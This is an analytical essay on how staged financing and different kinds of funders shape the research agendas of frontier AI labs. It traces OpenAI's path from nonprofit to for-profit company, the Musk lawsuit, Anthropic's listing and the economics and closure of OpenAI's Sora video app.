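Under staged financing, investors pay for only a year or two of a company's work at a time. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied 794 companies and found that venture funds checked more often on those in research-heavy industries with few physical assets. Staging lets the fund gather information and, as Gompers notes, keep the option to stop paying.

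Founders would often prefer to get all the money at once. In the model in *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018), a company that raises more up front can run its project more cheaply, but its investors give up the value of waiting to learn more and have more to lose if the founders' interests differ from their own. Gompers would expect investors to check often on a lab that rents its computers and spends most of its budget on experiments.

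Staging creates the early pressure that is missing from the required-value formula. Suppose a lab has $7 billion in hand and no revenue. It spends $0.5 billion in its first year, and its costs triple every year, a rate within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for the frontier. Three years cost

0.5 + 1.5 + 4.5 = $6.5 billion.

The fourth year costs $13.5 billion, so the lab runs out of money about two weeks into it. It has to start raising more well before then, because deals with later-stage funds took an average of 106 days to close in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. The lab therefore needs something to show investors during its third year, however long its research takes.

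Doubling the initial funding from $7 billion to $14 billion would keep the lab going for only about half a year longer. Lasting all seven years of the earlier example without revenue would take about $547 billion. If the lab raised the missing $540 billion by selling only 30 percent of its shares, investors would have to value it at around $1.8 trillion, more than the $1.4 trillion that would have counted as success. At this rate of growth, a lab cannot wait seven years for its first revenue on the terms the fund assumed.

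How fast costs grow matters more than the starting sum. If costs doubled each year instead of tripling, the original $7 billion would last almost four years, and seven years would cost $63.5 billion. If the lab held its costs at $0.5 billion a year, it could go fourteen years without a customer. The lab has to go back to investors for money so soon because it is trying to keep up with the frontier. If it accepted slower growth in its computing, it could wait longer with the same backers.

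### What can stand in for revenue

A lab without revenue has to give investors another reason to fund the next round, and reputation is often enough at first. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47 percent of venture firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, compared with 13 percent for the product and 10 percent for the business model. A fifth of the firms did not forecast companies' cash flows.

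Funds that invest in more mature companies give business factors more weight than the team, and only 7 percent of them did not use forecasts. A famous founder is therefore most persuasive when a company is raising small sums, and the benefit of the founder's reputation fades quickly if the founder leaves.

Research results can replace reputation as a reason to fund a lab, as when it beats its rivals on a hard test or shows that a new method works. These results become less persuasive once a rival matches them, which may take only months at the frontier. If a lab keeps its methods secret, outsiders also cannot easily check what it has achieved.

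An investor may also pay because someone else is likely to pay more later. Over 90 percent of the firms in the survey thought that private companies valued at more than $1 billion were overvalued, yet just under 40 percent had invested in one. Gompers and colleagues call this a puzzle. The firms may have expected to sell at a still higher price, since they named the expected sale of their shares as the most important factor in valuing a company. While valuations keep rising, early investors and employees can profit by selling some shares to new investors before the lab has any revenue.

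This stops working when valuations stop rising. Many investors hold anti-dilution rights, which give them extra shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price, and liquidation preferences, which pay them before other shareholders if the company fails or is sold cheaply. A fall in price therefore hurts founders and employees most, and researchers paid partly in shares may start to leave.

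Even fast-growing revenue does not guarantee a lab the valuation it wants. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sought as much as $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, although its revenue had grown by about half in one quarter. The new valuation was still 47 percent higher than March's. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI presented the round as a step towards a stock market listing in 2027, so investors could hope to sell their shares fairly soon.

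### Who waits, and who can insist

Venture funds are no longer the main source of money for the largest labs. Other funders want different things and have different ways of getting them.

| Funder | What it wants | How long it waits | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | To sell its shares at several times the price | About ten years in all, with a new decision at each round | Board seats, first claim on the proceeds of a sale |
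| Strategic investor | Chip or cloud sales, models to resell, a gain on its shares | For years, while the lab keeps buying | Minimum purchases, revenue shares, access to models |
| Lender | Interest and repayment | Until the next payment is due | Seizure of assets or control after a default |
| Public shareholders | A higher share price or dividends | As long as each one likes | Votes and lawsuits, if they hold enough shares |
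| Founders with voting control | Their own aims for the lab, and often wealth too | As long as the money lasts | The choice of some or all directors, but not new investment |
| Parent company | Better products, or protection for its main business | As long as its main business can pay | Budget, staff and release dates |
| Donor | Progress on a cause | Usually one grant at a time | The terms of the grant |
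| Government | Security, prestige or public research | Until the next budget or election | Budgets, contracts and law |

Venture funds can demand a lot from a company that disappoints them. Gornall's (2019) summary of the survey, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, cites earlier research in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public. Funds also typically last ten years, with extensions of up to three, and must eventually return money to the institutions that invested in them.

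Strategic investors can be more patient because they get part of their money back early. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents the agency obtained about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The labs had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud services. One cloud company reasoned that this spending carried little risk for it, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money.

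In an invented example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. At a 40 percent profit margin, the investor soon gets $3.2 billion back. For the $32 billion lab in the earlier example, this would lower the value needed for success from $1.4 trillion to just under $1 trillion.

A cloud company profits from renting machines to a lab whether the lab uses them for research or for customers. On those terms alone, a lab could pay its backer for years without selling anything. But other parts of these deals depend on products. The FTC found revenue-sharing terms and rights to put the labs' models into the investors' own software. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud. In 2025, according to Peterson, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies'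 marketplaces, and about 16 percent of those sales went to fees.

Strategic investors also pay in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. Google's contract caps its stake at 15 percent, which limits its formal power as a shareholder. The chip maker Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so it can gain from their demand for chips whichever of them succeeds.

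A lender gains nothing extra if the lab makes a great discovery, so it has little reason to wait for one. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors traces about $35 billion of debt financing a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. The guarantee protects the lenders if Anthropic cannot pay, but Anthropic still needs cash to pay its rent on fixed dates.

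Public shareholders can sell their shares at any time, but they cannot ask the company for their money back. Anthropic's listing raised about $78.8 billion after fees, and a private sale of shares alongside it added $26.0 billion, according to Vonk. Anthropic would keep that cash if its share price fell, but the lower price would matter when it next needed to raise money, and to employees who hold shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders control just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside shareholders cannot force the company to seek faster profits by voting for it.

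These arrangements did not drive investors away, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reported that by the fourth day of Anthropic's investor presentations, orders had reached about six times the number of shares on offer. These orders came even though the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and might have given up revenue as a result. Investors will evidently accept some restraint from a fast-growing lab, but they have not yet shown that they would accept it from one with falling sales.

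Parent companies, donors and governments may not want a return on shares, but their funding can still come in stages. Donors who renew grants every year and parliaments that vote on annual budgets repeatedly decide whether to keep funding a lab, so the lab can face pressure on its research agenda even if nobody asks for a product.

### Can the labs become profitable?

If the leading labs never make a profit, investors will eventually stop funding them, even if they accepted something other than revenue for a while. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a forum essay from May 2026, suggests as a rough estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic might raise $250 billion to $500 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, but would be very unlikely to raise over $1 trillion at a valuation of more than $4 trillion. On these estimates, a lab that is still losing money could raise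 about one more round.

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the usual ways of becoming profitable will work. A lab that cut research would lose its place at the frontier. Raising prices is difficult because customers can switch easily and makers of open models can catch up in six to twelve months, partly through distillation. Once several suppliers offer similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, leaving little to pay for research.

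Anthropic's listing raised over $100 billion six months later, but this does not refute the first argument, because Anthropic was close to breaking even. Protos' *LIVE* notes that it had made a profit, on its own adjusted measure, in each of the previous two quarters. The listing shows that investors will put very large sums into a lab near profitability, which the essay does not deny. OpenAI is a better test because its losses are so large. The $15 billion it raised in November would cover about four months of its adjusted operating loss at the third quarter's rate. The small round shows that investors had a limit on price, but it does not mean that OpenAI is running out of money, since it had also secured commitments of $122 billion in March.

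There is now stronger evidence against the argument about cheap copies. Anthropic kept most of its revenue after serving and selling costs in the first half of 2026, although open models were only a few months behind. Peterson suggests that copies may do less damage than expected because a company that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it and systems to serve customers, and because rivals may stop giving their models away once they come close to the frontier.

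Anthropic's margin could still shrink. On the software platform Vercel, customers bought nearly twice as many tokens from OpenAI in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at list prices rose by only about 15 percent. Axios reports that some companies are looking for cheaper models. NDTV Profit reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, and that two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic could lose such customers much faster than it could get out of its compute contracts.

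*How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* predicts that labs will respond by keeping their best models to themselves and using them to make money directly. Its main example is financial trading, an industry with net revenue of around $200 billion a year. A trading method is worth less once a second firm has it, so a lab might earn more by trading with its model than by selling access to it. Trading could not support the largest labs, since the whole industry earns less than the $347 billion that OpenAI alone needs in Peterson's easier case. A lab with costs of a few billion dollars a year could cover them with a small share of the industry's revenue, without any customers, but it would then have a strong reason to direct its researchers toward whatever helped its traders.

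## OpenAI: from a nonprofit research lab to a product company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity with no products. By 2026, about 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI made this change through a series of funding decisions and gave a reason for each. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself or from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the lab and now runs a competitor. Each side has picked the documents that help it, so what the founders wrote to one another before they fell out is more reliable than what they said in court.

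### A billion dollars promised

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Altman proposed a nonprofit. Musk doubted the idea and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) later published. The founders chose the nonprofit anyway and said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

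Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, planned to raise $100 million. In another set of emails, which OpenAI (2024) released that March, Musk replied that this figure would sound hopeless. He told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

OpenAI later disclosed that donors eventually gave $137 million in cash. It puts Musk's share at less than $45 million. Musk testified that he gave roughly $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Cloud companies added credits and discounts worth at least $100 million. Altogether, the nonprofit received about a quarter of the sum it had announced.

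Even without investors or customers, the researchers had to impress people. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months to show that it was "for real" and to make talented people take notice. Although OpenAI was a charity, it competed with Google for staff, which gave it a reason to favour research that looked good quickly.

### The founders decide they need billions

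Sutskever told Musk in the same exchange that powerful ideas come from top people, and that huge clusters of computers are useful but matter less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind and attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. Earlier, extra machines had only let a lab run more experiments at once, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and Sutskever thought a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

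In July 2017 he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. He estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000. He expected the increase to cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

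Donations could easily cover the first year. But if a computing bill of $18 million tripled every year, it would use up all $137 million in donations in about two years and five months, even without salaries.

OpenAI's costs also depended on the founders' ambitions. Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed began with the best AI results every year and included an overwhelming advantage in hardware. A lab willing to stay a year or two behind Google could have relied on donations for longer, but the founders did not want to run such a lab, and Musk thought it would be irrelevant.

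They considered several ways to pay:

- They discussed merging with Cerebras, a startup that was designing AI chips.
- Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given it a budget of $1 billion straight away. The staff did not want to work at Tesla.
- They thought about an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells newly created digital tokens to the public. Musk refused to support it because he expected it to destroy OpenAI's credibility.
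- Brockman sketched a path that led from a nonprofit to a company and then to a government project, with two question marks where the date should have been.
- They could ask for more donations.
- They could set up a company and sell shares in it.

The founders agreed in 2017 to create a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. The others refused because they did not want one person to control AGI. Musk then stopped his donations of $5 million a quarter, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, helped pay salaries.

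In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he had found "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments" among potential funders. They were willing to put in much more money if they could get a return. This is some of the best evidence on whether donations could have paid for frontier research, because Brockman wrote it years before anyone sued.

Staff pay, as well as the cost of compute, pushed the founders toward a company. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and a nonprofit cannot offer its staff shares. The founders also stood to gain personally. In August 2017 Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" At the trial, Local News Matters reported, he agreed that he had paid nothing for his stake and that it was worth close to $30 billion. He explained that a billion dollars would have made the effort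 worthwhile. The founders' financial interest doesn't disprove the estimates of computing costs, but it is a reason to check them rather than take OpenAI's word that it had no alternative.

OpenAI made the change well before it expected to run out of money. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Less than three months later, OpenAI announced its new company.

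### Capped profits and the first product

OpenAI (2019) called the company it created a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

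In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a speaker for OpenAI explained that donors to a nonprofit are much harder to persuade than investors because they never get any of their money back. OpenAI nonetheless warned its investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The warning appeared on the company's website, according to Heise's *Investments are donations*. Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's mission came before their returns.

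These terms were less restrictive for investors than they might seem. An investor who wants 30 percent a year for seven years needs to get back 6.3 times the original sum on average. If the investor loses everything whenever the return falls short of the cap, the chance of reaching the cap must be at least 6.3 percent with a cap of 100 times and 70 percent with a cap of nine times. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, so later investors were willing to accept a much tighter limit than the first ones while OpenAI needed a few billion dollars.

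The first round raised a little over $100 million from backers including Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. OpenAI thought it would need around $10 billion to build AGI, and Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, was already describing Microsoft's investment as tiny compared with the eventual cost.

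In March 2019 OpenAI said that it would work exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. The plan lasted about a year, until OpenAI began selling developers access to its language models in 2020.

OpenAI raised its first billion dollars from a strategic investor, Microsoft, without a product, but said it could not raise the next sum that way. Staged financing usually works like this. OpenAI could have made the money last longer by growing more slowly, at the risk of losing its place at the frontier. It also had some choice about what to sell, since access for developers is very different from a chatbot for the public.

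### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", to learn how people would use it. It already had paying customers, so the need for a product does not by itself explain the release. OpenAI started selling a subscription about two months later. By December 2024, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Microsoft received a capped share of future profits but no seat on the nonprofit's board. Altman testified in court that Microsoft's money gave OpenAI enough computing power to create both frontier models and commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

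ChatGPT made it much harder for OpenAI to go back to being a research lab. Closing ChatGPT would hardly have changed the company's annual loss, because sales only just covered the cost of serving and selling it. But its popularity was OpenAI's best argument for the next round of investment, and no investor would have liked to see the company give it up. OpenAI could have kept the preview small in 2022 without losing much, but two years later, giving up that popularity would have made it much harder to raise money.

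### What happened to the cap

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company without caps on profits. OpenAI had already accepted these terms when it said publicly in December 2024 that investors at this scale needed conventional shares.

The December plan would also have taken control from the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would have hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

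In May, OpenAI also gave a new reason for removing the cap. It said a cap made sense when one lab looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. In December, it had described the cap as an obstacle to raising money. Both reasons may be true, but the terms of the $6.6 billion round make the financial one easier to believe.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors shared the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our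 structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation will get extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the cap, and the value of that claim depends on how high the cap was. *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft*, an essay hostile to the restructuring, cites Matt Levine's estimate that investors could have received about $272 billion in total. The following comparison of the nonprofit's position under the two systems uses that figure and ignores the extra shares and any later dilution.

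| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if the total is below about $368 billion and worse if it is above. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time.

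The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI had reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have lifted $272 billion to about $680 billion in five years. OpenAI also might never have reached $1 trillion if the caps had kept investors away.

OpenAI probably did have to drop the cap on investors' returns to raise as much money as it wanted. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it didn't have to, since investors put in far more money after the nonprofit had kept control. Perhaps they expected that control to make little practical difference. Every director of the Foundation except the head of the safety committee also joined the company's board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman, who runs the company and sits on the Foundation's board, whether he could fire himself, and Altman said he had no present intention of doing so.

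### The 2026 funding round and the delayed listing

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) made its case largely by pointing to its products, saying that ChatGPT's popularity with consumers was helping it sell to workplaces and that developers were building on its models. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to AI labs, promised about two thirds of the total.

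In June the company took a step towards listing by giving US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, known as an S-1. It said in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had not decided when to list, and that some of what it wanted to do would be easier while it was private. But one executive told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", according to The Journal's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

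On 11 September Altman ruled out a public listing in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" because of worries about AI safety, and said OpenAI was under no pressure to list. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes the alarm that week, after AI agents had broken into websites and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He added that he was happy to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

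OpenAI had more or less settled on going public in 2027 before Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting. The *New York Times* reported in June that the company was leaning towards 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after it listed. In August Friar, the finance chief, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if business kept picking up. It is therefore doubtful that OpenAI put off a profitable step for the sake of safety, which would have been good evidence against the claim that investors control what labs do.

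In other remarks, Friar told staff that a listing is "another fundraise" and that the $122 billion "gives us flexibility" (Financial Express, 2026). Excluding the conditional part of Amazon's money, OpenAI had commitments of $87 billion. That would cover about 21 months of operating losses at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, so OpenAI can choose when to raise more.

Waiting had drawbacks for OpenAI, which counts in Altman's favour. It delayed one of the two events that would release Amazon's $35 billion, and it let Anthropic reach public investors first. But OpenAI presented its disappointing private round that autumn as a step towards a listing in 2027, so it had only postponed its dealings with public shareholders.

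The delay did not slow sales either. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms the day before Altman's interview. Altman also told employees that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. One would expect a company with plenty of cash to delay selling shares whatever its motives, so holding back a model that customers wanted would be much stronger evidence of independence.

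### Who gets the compute

OpenAI's most public dispute over research began with a promise of compute. In July 2023 it set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

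This case fits the idea of pressure on the research agenda unusually well because OpenAI had named a figure in advance. But it does not show where the missing compute went. Managers may have given it to ChatGPT or to training the next model, and a lab without customers would also want to train its next model.

There was a similar argument about long-term research. In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was moving people and compute from experimental projects to the models behind ChatGPT, and that researchers working on other kinds of AI often got too little compute or none. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, had left in January, saying that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account and said that long-term, foundational research still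 took most of the company's compute and investment.

OpenAI booked a little over 60 percent of its 2025 payments to Microsoft as research and development, which gives Chen some support. But training the next version of ChatGPT's model also counts as research in a company's accounts. Chen and the researchers who left could both be right if most compute goes to research and most of that research improves one family of models. OpenAI has not published how much compute goes to work with no planned product, which would settle the matter.

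Some resignations over safety have little to do with products. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly in developing ever more capable systems. The same accusation could be made against a lab that sold nothing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, described a race in which the first company to build AGI might control much of the world's economy. A company that believed this would have a reason to hurry even before it had customers.

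### Could donors have paid?

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to examine whether OpenAI needed to become a business. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by taking gifts for a public purpose and using them for private gain. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but sent the claim to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

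On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

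Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Several months later, he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had not granted the separate final judgment he needs to appeal before the rest of the case ends. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still open, though the judge has expressed doubts about them and appointed a mediator. Musk's companies have brought a separate competition case in Texas over chatbots on the iPhone. A jury will hear it in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

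The court therefore did not decide whether gifts could have paid for OpenAI's research, but the witnesses argued about it. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. He said he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, far less than they needed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could raise $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy.

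The two men were talking about different years. In 2019 OpenAI was trying to raise its first $1 billion and expected to need about $10 billion. Stanford's $3 billion is three times what Microsoft invested that year, so a gift on that scale was at least conceivable, though Stanford has generations of wealthy graduates and OpenAI had a handful of donors. Altman's $200 billion is close to the value of the Foundation's stake by the time of the trial and is a poor guide to what the lab needed in 2019.

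OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about seven times Stanford's $3 billion, and nothing in the evidence suggests that donors would have covered it. They might have supported a smaller lab for several more years, especially one that did not insist on the best results every year. The founders had some evidence that donors were interested, but they found investors much more willing and stopped looking for gifts on that scale.

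## Video apps, advertising and companion chatbots

OpenAI had decided by 2020 that it needed something to sell, but that doesn't explain why it would sell a video app. According to the fifth premise of the argument, chatbots and media products are the quickest sources of revenue. Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, is the obvious test case because Altman publicly linked it to the cost of compute.

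### The launch of Sora

OpenAI previewed a video model called Sora in February 2024. On 30 September 2025 it released a better version with a phone app that resembled TikTok. Users typed a description to get a short clip, often with themselves or a friend in it, and scrolled through clips that other people had made. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* that the company raised these dangers itself when it introduced the app ("slop" is a common word for cheap AI-generated content). Altman said that OpenAI would close Sora if it did not improve users' lives, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*.

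The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, even though people needed an invitation to use it. It also drew a great deal of scorn. The most popular reply to the announcement on X was "Finally, pure slop", according to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, and many critics asked what the app had to do with building AGI for the benefit of humanity. They could point to a blog post Altman had published earlier that month. It warned that without more computing, OpenAI might have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children, according to Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025).

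Altman replied to one of the critics on X, "We do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science," and said OpenAI was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He then mentioned making people smile and, he hoped, earning some money towards the compute, and ended by saying that a company's best path is not always simple.

Sora is weaker support for the fifth premise than it first appears. Altman said he hoped it would make some money, but he did not say that OpenAI had to build it. Investors hardly needed a video app to persuade them to invest either. In the same week, Platformer notes, they bought $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

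Other complaints were about harm. Users soon filled Sora with fake videos of celebrities and political leaders, according to Ubergizmo (2026). In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen sent OpenAI a letter objecting to the app. Its author told Fortune (2025) that people could no longer trust what they saw, and that users were harassing women with fetishistic videos that got past the app's ban on nudity. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the faults of other social media. Later, people inside the company worried that low-quality clips would damage its brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

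### What Sora cost and what it earned

The best-known estimate of Sora's cost is probably much too high. *Forbes* supposed that a quarter of the app's 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day, and an analyst put the cost of a ten-second clip at $1.30. Windows Central reproduces the sum:

4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $15 million a day.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported a figure of about $1 million a day, and found that daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell by half. *Forbes* had therefore assumed that the number of people posting ten videos a day was higher than the app's peak number of daily users.

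Even $1 million a day pays for a lot of computing. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that one GPU takes about 40 minutes to make a ten-second clip. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day pays for roughly 770,000 clips, enough to keep about 21,000 GPUs running around the clock. When Sutskever asked for more machines in 2017, he wanted 5,000 much slower ones for the whole lab.

In-app purchases fell far short of this cost. They peaked at $540,000 in December 2025 and fell to $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. At $1 million a day, the best month's purchases would have paid for about half a day. Purchases over the app's whole life came to $2.1 million, by an estimate that Ubergizmo cites, while costs at that rate would have reached about $175 million by the time OpenAI announced the closure.

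Most of Sora's revenue, however, came not from in-app purchases but from people who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT and got extra use of Sora as part of the plan, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them subscribed for the videos. To bring in $1 million a day, Sora would have had to attract about 1.5 million new $20 subscribers, even if all their fees were credited to Sora. That is more people than used the app on its busiest day. A month after the launch, the head of the Sora team, Bill Peebles, called the economics "completely unsustainable", as Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported.

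### Why OpenAI closed it

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computers on fewer projects when every frontier lab was short of processing power. OpenAI had already moved Sora's machines to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said that developers' access would end on 24 September.

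The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which had licensed more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money changed hands. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports that Disney had also agreed to become a major customer for OpenAI's other products. The closure therefore put some of OpenAI's business revenue at risk as well.

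"It's always about compute," Altman said of the decision. Six months earlier, he had mentioned the need for compute as a reason to welcome an app like this.

The two remarks are compatible in principle. A product can help pay for the chips it uses if it earns more than they cost. But when a lab can't get enough chips, the product also has to earn more per chip than anything else the lab could run. Sora seems to have done neither. In its best month, in-app purchases brought in less than two cents for each dollar of cost at the *Journal*'s rate. Anthropic's products, sold mostly to businesses, were by then earning about three times what they cost to serve and sell.

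The need for money could still explain why OpenAI launched Sora, if the company meant to build an audience first and find the revenue later. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, saw the app as a bet on selling advertisements alongside slop. But there were other reasons to launch it, which a lab with unlimited funds could also have had. Meta had released its own feed of AI videos a week earlier. OpenAI also wanted video models for research into how objects behave in the physical world, which matters for robots, and it kept the Sora team on that work after the app closed.

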